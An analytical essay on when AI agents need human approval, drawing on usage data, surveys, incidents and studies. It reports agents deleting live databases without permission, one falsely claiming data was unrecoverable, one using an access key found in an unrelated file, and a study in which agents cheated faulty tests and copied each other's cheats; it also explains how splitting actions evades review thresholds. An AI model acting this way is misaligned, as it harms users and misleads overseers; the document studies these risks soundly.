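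Anthropic could follow users over time only in Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Part of this increase may come from people changing a default they never wanted, since Claude Code asks for approval of every action unless the user changes the settings. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is one stretch of work, which ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

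Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them, and it advises governments against requiring approval of every action. Anthropic sells agents and would benefit from that policy, but Narayanan and Kapoor, who don't have the same interest, hold a similar view. Monitoring suits programming because people can usually test code before releasing it. It offers much less protection when an agent's command takes effect immediately.

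An agent can also stop and ask for human input. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. Narayanan and Kapoor favour this kind of escalation, but Anthropic concedes that Claude may not stop at the right moments. Only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting.

Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The threshold model predicts this drop in interventions, because a lower error rate makes each check less useful. All of these figures end in early 2026, and agents have improved a lot since then, so people may now require approval for much less.

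### Firms that report pulling back

Two business surveys from later in 2026, by contrast, seem to show companies becoming less willing to remove human approval. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat's survey of companies that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75% of respondents said they already let agents make some changes to live systems after automated tests alone, or were working towards allowing it within a year, compared with 56% in August. The share expecting to keep human approval for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

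About 118 of the August survey's 140 respondents worked at companies that deploy such agents. Even a random sample of 118 people would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, and this sample was not random, because VentureBeat surveyed separate, self-selected groups of readers and panel members each month. A larger share of the August group made final decisions about buying AI, but the figure also fell among those decision-makers, from 88% to 61%.

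August's 56% consists of 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, only for specific low-risk agents or changes, and 24% that were still building towards it. The article doesn't divide July's 75% in the same way, so the fall to 56% may reflect companies dropping plans rather than withdrawing permission they had already given. The share that expected human review to grow most among reliability investments was nearly unchanged, at 31% in July and 30% in August.

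The respondents had reason to be cautious. Plumb reports that, among those whose companies test agents before release, 61% had in the previous year seen an agent or another AI feature pass internal tests and then cause a failure that customers noticed. If so, the tests overstated the systems' reliability, and some companies may have underestimated the error rate when they planned to drop review.

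The other survey comes from the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. According to Blake (2026), in *Autonomous AI Forces a Key Enterprise Architecture Choice*, the share of technology companies that had identified high-risk uses in which agents may not decide alone rose from 22% to 67% in one quarter. Blake dates the survey's release to October but doesn't give its sample size.

KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q1 2026* (2026) found that 43% of companies across all industries had identified banned uses of AI agents. The survey covered 237 leaders of American organisations with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, with separate surveys of 100 leaders in technology and in two other industries. KPMG's *Q2 2026 AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Technology* (2026) also covered 100 leaders but doesn't give a figure for these bans.

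With 100 respondents in each quarter, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a jump from 22% to 67%. But KPMG's results have moved sharply before. KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q3 2025* (2025) lists four precautions, including human oversight of agents and buying agents from trusted suppliers, and the share of respondents choosing each one rose by 16 to 19 percentage points in a single quarter. When such different answers rise together, a change in who responded, or in how many options each person ticked, is at least as plausible an explanation as a change in policy.

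A company also counts towards the 67% if it has identified even one such use. Blake writes that every technology company in the survey had deployed agents by then. A company that is giving agents more work has more reason to write down what they may not do, so bans and unreviewed decisions could both increase. This would still fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view if the bans cover the right decisions.

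KPMG's *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey Q2 2026* (2026), which covered 204 leaders, also asked what leads a company to override an AI system's output. This tests more directly whether firms treat high-stakes decisions differently. Conflict with legal or regulatory requirements was named by 47%, and low confidence or quality scores by 43%. A risk threshold set in advance was named by 29%, fewer than the 33% who said that overrides happen case by case without formal criteria. The most common way of managing agents' risks, which 52% chose, was to have a person validate the outputs without overseeing each action. A person who checks only the finished report can't recall an email that the agent sent while preparing it.

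Some companies may be scaling back AI agents for reasons unrelated to safety. Technology Magazine's *While AI Scales, Capabilities Are Tested* (2026) cites a global KPMG survey in which nearly half of business leaders said they had scaled back agents because the costs outweighed the benefits. A company that stops using an agent no longer needs to review it, and a decision made to save money can be mistaken for caution about risk.

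Banks and insurers may sort decisions more by how routine they are than by their size. In *Should AI agents be making financial decisions?* (Mills, 2026), Maik Taro Wehmeyer, whose company Taktile sells them decision software, describes claims systems that let routine cases through and send unusual ones to a person. Firms start with simple cases and automate more as the agent proves accurate. Wehmeyer warns that managers can easily track the share of cases handled without a person, but that this share can rise while the system approves bad loans. An insurer that wants people to check large claims as well as unusual ones has to add a rule based on the amount.

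### What changed after agents deleted data

Three well-known accidents show how companies respond when an agent does something destructive without approval.

In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit's programming agent when it deleted a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. He had told it to change nothing without his permission, but nothing in the software made it wait for his approval. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would separate test databases from live ones automatically, make it easier to restore data and add a mode in which the agent could plan but not act.

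The second accident happened at Amazon. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, work on a cloud system two months earlier. Kiro deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which interrupted for 13 hours a service that customers in part of China used to track their spending. Kiro normally asks for authorisation, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and no second person had to approve the change. Amazon blamed the engineer's access settings rather than the AI, and said the same thing could have happened with any other tool. Amazon then required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

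In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms, along with the backups stored beside it. The founder, Jer Crane, said the deletion took nine seconds. The agent, which ran in the programming tool Cursor on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been working on a test system when it ran into a login problem and found an access key in an unrelated file. The key was created for managing web addresses, but it also allowed data to be deleted. The hosting company, Railway, recovered the database and changed the command so that it no longer deletes data immediately.

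Only Amazon responded by requiring a person to approve more changes. Replit mainly put a barrier between the agent and live data, and Railway added a delay. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend both kinds of safeguard. The delay would have helped Crane more than monitoring, because few people could notice and stop a deletion within nine seconds.

The accidents cast some doubt on whether organisations match permissions to stakes from the start. Amazon didn't expect its engineer to have such broad access, and Crane did not know what the key allowed. An organisation can't withhold a dangerous permission that it doesn't know an agent has. The companies tightened their controls only after the damage, most of which they could repair. These three cases became famous partly because somebody chose to describe them in public, so they are weak evidence of how often such accidents happen.

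### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Medicine is a harder test because an agent's mistake can injure someone who did not choose its permissions. Utah regulators decided in advance how much of the work Doctronic's system could do without a physician.

The state separated low-stakes from high-stakes decisions mainly by limiting which drugs the pilot covers. The pilot allows renewals but not new prescriptions, and it excludes painkillers with a potential for abuse, attention deficit disorder drugs and injections. Doctronic says its system refers uncertain cases to a physician and that its malpractice insurance covers the system's decisions. Several of the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor expect are therefore in place before physicians stop approving renewals.

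For the drugs that remain on the list, physicians stop reviewing renewals in stages, and how much this protects patients depends on how the state counts cases. In the first stage, physicians review renewals in advance. Healthesystems says this stage covers 250 patients, while Ars Technica reported in January 2026 that it covered 250 renewals for each class of drug. With 192 drugs, 250 patients would be an average of 1.3 per drug. Most would be taking common drugs, so physicians might never check a renewal of a rarely prescribed drug before the system began renewing it on its own. If the count is 250 renewals per class, and the drugs fell into, for example, 20 classes, physicians would have to check 5,000 renewals.

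Counting checks separately for each drug class fits the stakes better, because a good record with allergy tablets is weak evidence of safety with blood thinners. It also costs more. At two minutes per check and $150 an hour for a physician, 5,000 checks would cost $25,000 and 250 would cost $1,250.

Those sums are small for a pilot, but paying for review permanently would be a problem for the business. Doctronic charged patients $4 for a renewal when the pilot began, which covers 96 seconds of a physician's time at $150 an hour. The company could charge more or pay for review from other income, but at $4 a renewal it has a strong reason to end prior review as soon as Utah allows it. Perrone reported that physicians were still checking every order in July, which suggests that the state's conditions have slowed this down.

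Utah's plan is evidence against the claim that people will keep approving every decision that could seriously harm someone. As designed, it fits Narayanan and Kapoor's actual position much better, because it has a restricted list of drugs, a trial period and a regulator that has already removed some. Whether these safeguards are strong enough depends partly on what later reviews find, and on whether the state would bring back prior review if they found dangerous errors.

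### When a physician's check improves the result

*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that helps show when a physician's check would be worth having. Microsoft's system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On typical emergency cases, the system reached the right diagnosis 80% of the time, compared with 47% for the physicians.

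A physician who replaced every one of the system's diagnoses with their own would lower accuracy from 80% to 47%, even though the system's 20% error rate seems a strong argument for having someone check it. If a reviewer saw 100 cases and corrected 30% of the system's 20 errors, they would fix six diagnoses. Overall accuracy would improve only if they made fewer than six of the 80 correct diagnoses wrong.

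The physicians could still improve on the system's accuracy. If they were right as often on the 20 in 100 cases the system got wrong as on the others, they would know the answer in about nine of those 20. A reviewer who knew exactly when to overrule the system could then raise accuracy from 80% to about 89%. The actual gain depends on how well reviewers judge when to intervene, which a comparison of separate scores doesn't measure. The potential gain is also smaller if the cases that are hard for the system tend to be hard for physicians too.

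Checking a diagnosis may be easier than making one. A physician might never think of a rare disease but recognise that it fits once the system suggests it. But a wrong answer stated confidently could mislead a physician who would have been right without it, as happened to the radiologists reading mammograms.

The simulation leaves out what a physician in a real emergency department can notice, such as that a patient is struggling to breathe or seems frightened of the relative who is answering the questions. A reviewer who has examined the patient is therefore more likely to catch the system's errors than one who has only read the record.

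A missed heart attack also lowers accuracy by the same amount as a missed sprain. Suppose a reviewer changes ten minor diagnoses from right to wrong, at a cost of $1,000 each, and catches one fatal error that would have cost $10 million. The number of correct diagnoses falls by nine, so a hospital that judged its reviewers by accuracy alone would remove this one, even though the reviewer prevented almost $10 million of harm.

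## Whether many small actions can add up to a large one

Companies that require a person's approval for an AI agent's riskier actions usually judge each action separately. If only purchases above $1,000 need approval, an agent can spend $500,000 in a month by making 1,000 purchases of $500. This follows the rule, even though nobody decided to let the agent spend that much.

High stakes may not be enough to keep people in charge. Organisations might review every high-stakes decision and still end up in a situation they would never have approved, because no single decision that led to it had high stakes. An agent could gain control of a large budget, or a company could become unable to work without the agent, through actions that all fall below the review threshold. Tighter permissions for bigger actions would not prevent this. But a large number of unreviewed actions isn't dangerous in itself,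 so the argument also depends on other conditions, which simple arithmetic can identify.

### When losses do more than add up

Suppose the agent gets 1% of its purchases wrong, a wrong purchase wastes the full $500, and a reviewer who costs $5 per purchase catches 80% of the errors and adds none. Reviewing one purchase prevents $4 of expected loss and costs $5, so the company should skip the review. Reviewing all 1,000 purchases would prevent $4,000 of expected loss and cost $5,000, so the company should skip that too. If losses simply add up, the number of purchases doesn't affect whether review is worth its cost.

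Many small risks are also easier to bear than one large one. At the same error rate, a single $500,000 purchase has the same $5,000 expected loss as the 1,000 small ones, but it has a 1% chance of wasting the whole $500,000. If the 1,000 purchases are independent, they will almost always waste between $2,000 and $10,000 in total, an amount a company can budget for.

Now suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that the purchases together cause a further loss of $50 million. For example, the agent might have ordered the same cheap part from one supplier every time, so a fault in that part would stop all the company's factories at once. The expected further loss is $50,000, ten times the expected loss from ordinary errors. A reviewer who compares each order with its invoice won't notice the danger. Someone who spends $500 worth of time reading the whole list might notice it, and catching 80% of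 such cases would prevent $40,000 of expected loss.

| What the company reviews | Cost | Ordinary loss prevented | Joint loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each purchase separately | $5,000 | $4,000 | $0 |
| The whole list, once | $500 | $0 | $40,000 |

In general, let q be the chance of a joint loss, J its size, K the share of such cases that a review of the whole sequence catches, and C the cost of that review. The review pays when

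KqJ > C.

This condition doesn't depend on the size of each action. In the example, the $500 review would be worthwhile even if the chance of a joint loss were only slightly above one in 80,000.

The case for review is also stronger when errors tend to occur together. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a software fault makes the agent get all 1,000 purchases wrong, and otherwise it makes no mistakes. The expected loss is still $5,000, and checking every purchase still costs more than it saves. But if someone checks the first purchase before the others go ahead and has an 80% chance of spotting the fault, that one $5 check reduces the expected loss by $4,000.

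Shared faults also make some combined losses far more likely. If a company can absorb 20 or 30 wrong purchases but 50 would shut it down, independent errors at a rate of 1% will practically never cause a shutdown, but a fault that affects every purchase easily could.

The accumulation argument therefore depends on joint losses or correlated errors. Where it succeeds, it supports reviewing the whole sequence or a well-chosen sample, but gives little reason to approve each small action separately. The company must also bear enough of the joint loss to make paying for the review worthwhile. If its liability for that loss is capped at $50,000, reviewing the whole list saves it only $40, so it won't spend $500 on the review.

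### Drift, splitting and dependence

Many small actions can add up to a large result that nobody intended. The economist Alfred Kahn gave the example of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). The train was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people went by car, bus or air when they could (Futility Closet, *A Closed Road*, 2016). The railway lost too much revenue and closed the line in May 1959, which dismayed the people who had stopped using it.

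Kahn argues that a hundred customers can each make a small choice and together cause a large change that they might have voted against if asked. Suppose 1,000 travellers would each pay $50 a year to keep a train available for snowy days, and the line loses $40,000 a year. The line is worth keeping, but a railway that charges only for journeys can't collect the $50. An insurer could lose its experienced claims staff in the same way. Managers send routine claims to an AI agent because it is quicker, though each of them would want a person to handle the unusual ones. The staff are then left with too little work, so the company lets them go.

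Kahn's argument applies only if people valued something they weren't paying for. If the managers would not have paid to keep the claims staff even if they had known the full consequences, the insurer was right to let the staff go.

Splitting is different because someone intends the large result and divides it into parts to avoid a check. A manager who needs approval above $10,000 might pay a $30,000 bill in four instalments. Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from AI misuse in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. An attacker preparing a phishing email, which tricks the recipient into giving away access, can divide the work into tasks that are harmless by themselves, such as writing a persuasive message, and only the attacker knows how they fit together.

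This example supports a premise of the accumulation argument, that harmless steps can combine into a harmful whole. But a person who reviewed each request separately would have no more context than the model and would probably approve them all.

Small steps can also create a dependence that becomes too damaging to reverse. Hendrycks and colleagues expect competition to push people into losing control through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. In one of their examples, an army adopts automated defences and later can't remove them without leaving the country exposed.

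Suppose a bank replaces one of its 48 credit officers with software every month. It could reverse any one of these steps by hiring one person. After four years, reversing all of them would require hiring 48 people and rebuilding the training program that the bank closed along the way. The steps together may therefore be irreversible, even though none of them is by the definition used for single decisions.

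People can depend on a system without losing control of it. Switching off the power grid would do enormous harm, yet people still decide how to run it, what to charge for electricity and which power stations to build. The bank is in a worse position only if nobody who still works there understands its lending software well enough to change it. Hendrycks and colleagues expect this to happen but give no example of a company or army that has reached that point.

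### Risks that accumulate across a society

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh applies a similar idea to civilisation as a whole. An existential risk is one that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh describes an accumulative kind, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't recover from a further shock. Writers on AI have usually imagined a decisive catastrophe, such as a superintelligent system suddenly taking over.

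Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. By then, convincing fakes have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals routinely break into connected household devices, governments watch their citizens closely, and automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash, people are too distrustful to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into wars, whereas a society without these earlier problems might have survived the same attack.

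In terms of the formula, each disruption raises q, the chance that the next shock causes an enormous joint loss. Kasirzadeh describes how such a collapse could happen but doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, so the argument gives no way to estimate q and doesn't show that a collapse is likely.

Kasirzadeh answers two objections, one of which is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed when a local outbreak disrupted economies everywhere. That is a fair point about how quickly disruption spreads, but the pandemic also showed that a connected world can recover from severe disruption.

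The other objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh thinks this complexity is a reason to build better monitoring and look for early signs that a system is becoming unstable. Such signs can be unreliable even where data are plentiful, and the expected sign did not appear before the cryptocurrency crash of October 2025.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, harms that accumulate slowly, such as growing inequality, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust, matter far more than a takeover. They think these harms are unlikely to be existential, and they disagree with Kasirzadeh about the cause. Kasirzadeh's account relies heavily on people such as cyberattackers, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor worry about "the current path of capitalism". They are close to their critics on accumulating harms, since a company's financial controls and permission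 settings don't measure inequality or public trust.

### How people behave near a threshold

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the government, and some customers split their transactions to stay below that limit. Reporting differs from human review because the deposit goes through anyway, but it gives these customers a similar reason to split.

The simplest trick is to make two deposits of $9,000. Under eCFR's *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and the cash in or the cash out totals more than $10,000 in a business day. The bank must also combine transactions from all its domestic branches, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of a manual for bank examiners.

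A customer could instead deposit $9,000 on Monday and another $9,000 on Tuesday to avoid the report. The Code of Federal Regulations (2013) therefore also bans structuring, which means arranging transactions to evade reporting. A shop that takes in $9,000 of cash every day can deposit it without breaking this rule because it isn't splitting deposits to evade the report. The rule's weakness is that investigators have to establish the customer's purpose.

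Under the Code of Federal Regulations, businesses that receive cash, such as car dealers, have to add up related payments over 12 months. If a buyer pays for a car with $4,000 in cash each month, the third payment triggers a report.

Lowering the reporting limit makes it harder to avoid reports by splitting up a large sum, but it also means many more honest customers are reported. Moving $100,000 in cash without a report takes about ten deposits with a $10,000 limit and about a hundred with a $1,000 limit. American authorities have recently lowered some limits and raised others. For example, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) is requiring certain businesses that handle money transfers in Texas and New Mexico to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more, according to *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (Blankenship, 2026).

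PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher limits for banks and may take account of how long a bank has known a customer. In November, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve dropped a plan to lower the threshold for keeping records of some cross-border transfers from $3,000 to $250 (EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal*). The plan had been pending for six years (Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan*). A company that sets approval limits for an AI agent faces the same trade-off between missing split transactions and checking too many ordinary ones.

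Public officials also keep contract values just below limits. In 2006, the Czech Republic began letting public bodies choose which firms could bid for contracts below certain values, while larger contracts still had to be open to any bidder. *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts* (Palguta and Pertold, 2017) found that contracts then bunched just below the new limits, especially for construction and services. The manipulated contracts became three times as likely to go to anonymous firms, whose owners could stay hidden.

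Some officials may have wanted only to avoid the delay and paperwork of an open competition. The rise in winning firms with hidden owners is harder to explain innocently, because hiding its owners doesn't help a firm do better work.

Officials could have produced this bunching by splitting contracts or by understating their value, since they estimated each contract's value themselves before inviting bids. The difference matters for AI agents because a company can catch splitting by adding up transactions, but if the figures are understated, the total will be too low as well. If an agent rates the risk of its own actions, and only high ratings lead to human review, someone else needs to check the ratings.

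In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial manipulation just below similar limits in Italian public works, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. Whether people exploit a limit may therefore depend as much on who is in charge and whom they answer to as on where the limit is set.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

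The evidence from banks and governments is about people trying to avoid oversight. AI agents can make correlated errors without trying to avoid it, because they read and build on one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which ran on one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade special tricks to pass the tests and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. An agent cheated if it wrote code that produced the wrong answer the test expected, instead of failing the test or reporting it.

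Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated, compared with 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record. If the agents in a team of 16 each cheated independently 7% of the time, half or more of them would cheat in only about one team in 225,000. But in about 69% of teams, at least one agent would cheat. If an automatic check accepts that cheat and the other agents see that it was accepted, most of the team is likely to follow. A company that tests agents one at a time could therefore badly underestimate how often many of them will cheat together.

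The instructions alone could lead agents to cheat. In teams whose instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. When Vaid removed that sentence in a later experiment, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The other agents' cheating rate rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later, even though no cheat was marked as accepted. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

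Catching the cheats did not fully stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too. The rejected work stayed visible and showed other agents how to pass the test, whereas in the basic model of review, catching an error prevents its harm. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected work would help. Warnings from honest agents helped, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds. They worked much less well once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record.

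These results may not apply to every agent or workplace. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules. The experiments are good evidence that agents' errors can be correlated, but they don't show that these errors add up to a disaster.

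The available data on real agents can't fill that gap. Anthropic studied nearly a million tool calls but had to examine each action "in isolation" because it could not reliably link its customers' separate requests. Its finding that only 0.8% of actions were irreversible therefore applies to single calls. The study would have counted 1,000 refundable purchases as 1,000 reversible actions, even if together they left a company dependent on one supplier. Anthropic also has data on whole Claude Code sessions, but it comes overwhelmingly from programming.

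### Rules that count actions together

Companies can respond to the accumulation argument by reviewing totals as well as single actions. An aggregation rule counts many small actions together when deciding whether a person must review them. In the purchasing example, a company could require a $500 review of the whole list each time the agent spent another $100,000. The 1,000 purchases would require five reviews, costing $2,500 in total. That is half the cost of checking each purchase, and the reviews could prevent up to $40,000 of expected loss.

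The company has to decide whose actions to add together. Many copies of an agent can run at once, and two departments may use different agents to buy from the same supplier. Banks only have to add up transactions they know belong together. A company can link more of the related transactions if it makes all its agents pay through one account that records which person or department each one is working for.

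Choosing what to add up is harder. Money is easy to count, but in the example the danger came from relying on one supplier, and total spending might have looked normal. A spending total also wouldn't show that an agent had received one more login every week. A company that worries about an agent's power has to keep a list of the agent's permissions and review the whole list before adding to it.

Firm limits on money and access work even if nobody notices a pattern in the agent's actions. If an agent's account holds $50,000 and nobody refills it automatically, the agent can't spend more than that, however many purchases it makes. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for keeping power away from capable systems is most convincing here, because such a limit works whether the agent's errors are independent, correlated or deliberate. The combined loss can still exceed the limit, though, since $50,000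 of faulty parts can stop a factory.

A limit on each step is much weaker than a limit on the total. Under Aave's limit of 3% every three days, an agent that took the maximum step each time could multiply a number by about 36 in a year if no other limit applied. Boeing's MCAS had a similar flaw because it could repeat a limited movement of the tail, and it contributed to two fatal crashes.

Companies can also review what an agent has accumulated, including its debts, contracts and permissions. Banks already check a trader's total position as well as each trade, but this can fail too. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale discovered that one of its traders, Jérôme Kerviel, had built up about €50 billion of unauthorised positions. The bank lost €4.9 billion closing them. Kerviel had entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel out the real ones, so his total position looked small.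 The bank's controls had produced dozens of alerts, but staff accepted his explanations. A review of totals needs records that the person or agent under review can't alter, and reviewers who investigate warnings.

### Whether anyone would notice slow drift

Institutions are better at noticing that small actions add up when those actions come together in one place. Narayanan and Kapoor, for example, would counter phishing with filters that detect suspicious messages, browser protections and training for recipients, rather than by restricting the writing of emails. These defences can work even if every earlier step looked innocent, because the attack still has to reach its target.

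Slow drift may never include a single change large enough to notice. Suppose 10% of a company's decisions go unreviewed, and that share rises by two percentage points every quarter. In five years it will reach 50%, but a manager who compares each quarter only with the one before will never see a large change. Comparing every quarter with the same starting year would reveal the increase, provided the company records which decisions people really review. Counting reviewers' signatures would not reveal it if reviewers had begun approving cases in seconds.

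A company has managers who could look at the combined effect of many small decisions, but across an industry that may be nobody's job. If 200 hospitals each stop training staff in a skill that software now handles, any one of them could still expect to recruit skilled staff from the others. Kasirzadeh argues that risks can build up unnoticed because separate groups of experts study everyday harms and catastrophes. She proposes that regulators in different sectors share data, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole system. But while financial regulators can require banks to report their debts, few regulators could make hospitals or insurers report how many decisions they leave to software.

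Social media suggests that people may not notice harm in time, because its harms are hard to trace and regulators have been slow. The safeguard Narayanan and Kapoor usually cite is that accidents provoke a reaction, which works for a robotaxi crash. But drift might cause no accident until people needed a skill or a choice they had already lost, as happened to Ithaca's travellers when the train stopped running.

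According to Living Economics, Kahn's remedy is to put the large choice to people as a single decision, although governments often fail to do so because of special interests or a lack of foresight. A company could do this with little effort. Once a year, its directors could review everything its agents now do without human review and decide whether they would hand it all over at once. If not, they could still take some of it back, as long as they had kept enough people who knew how to do the work.
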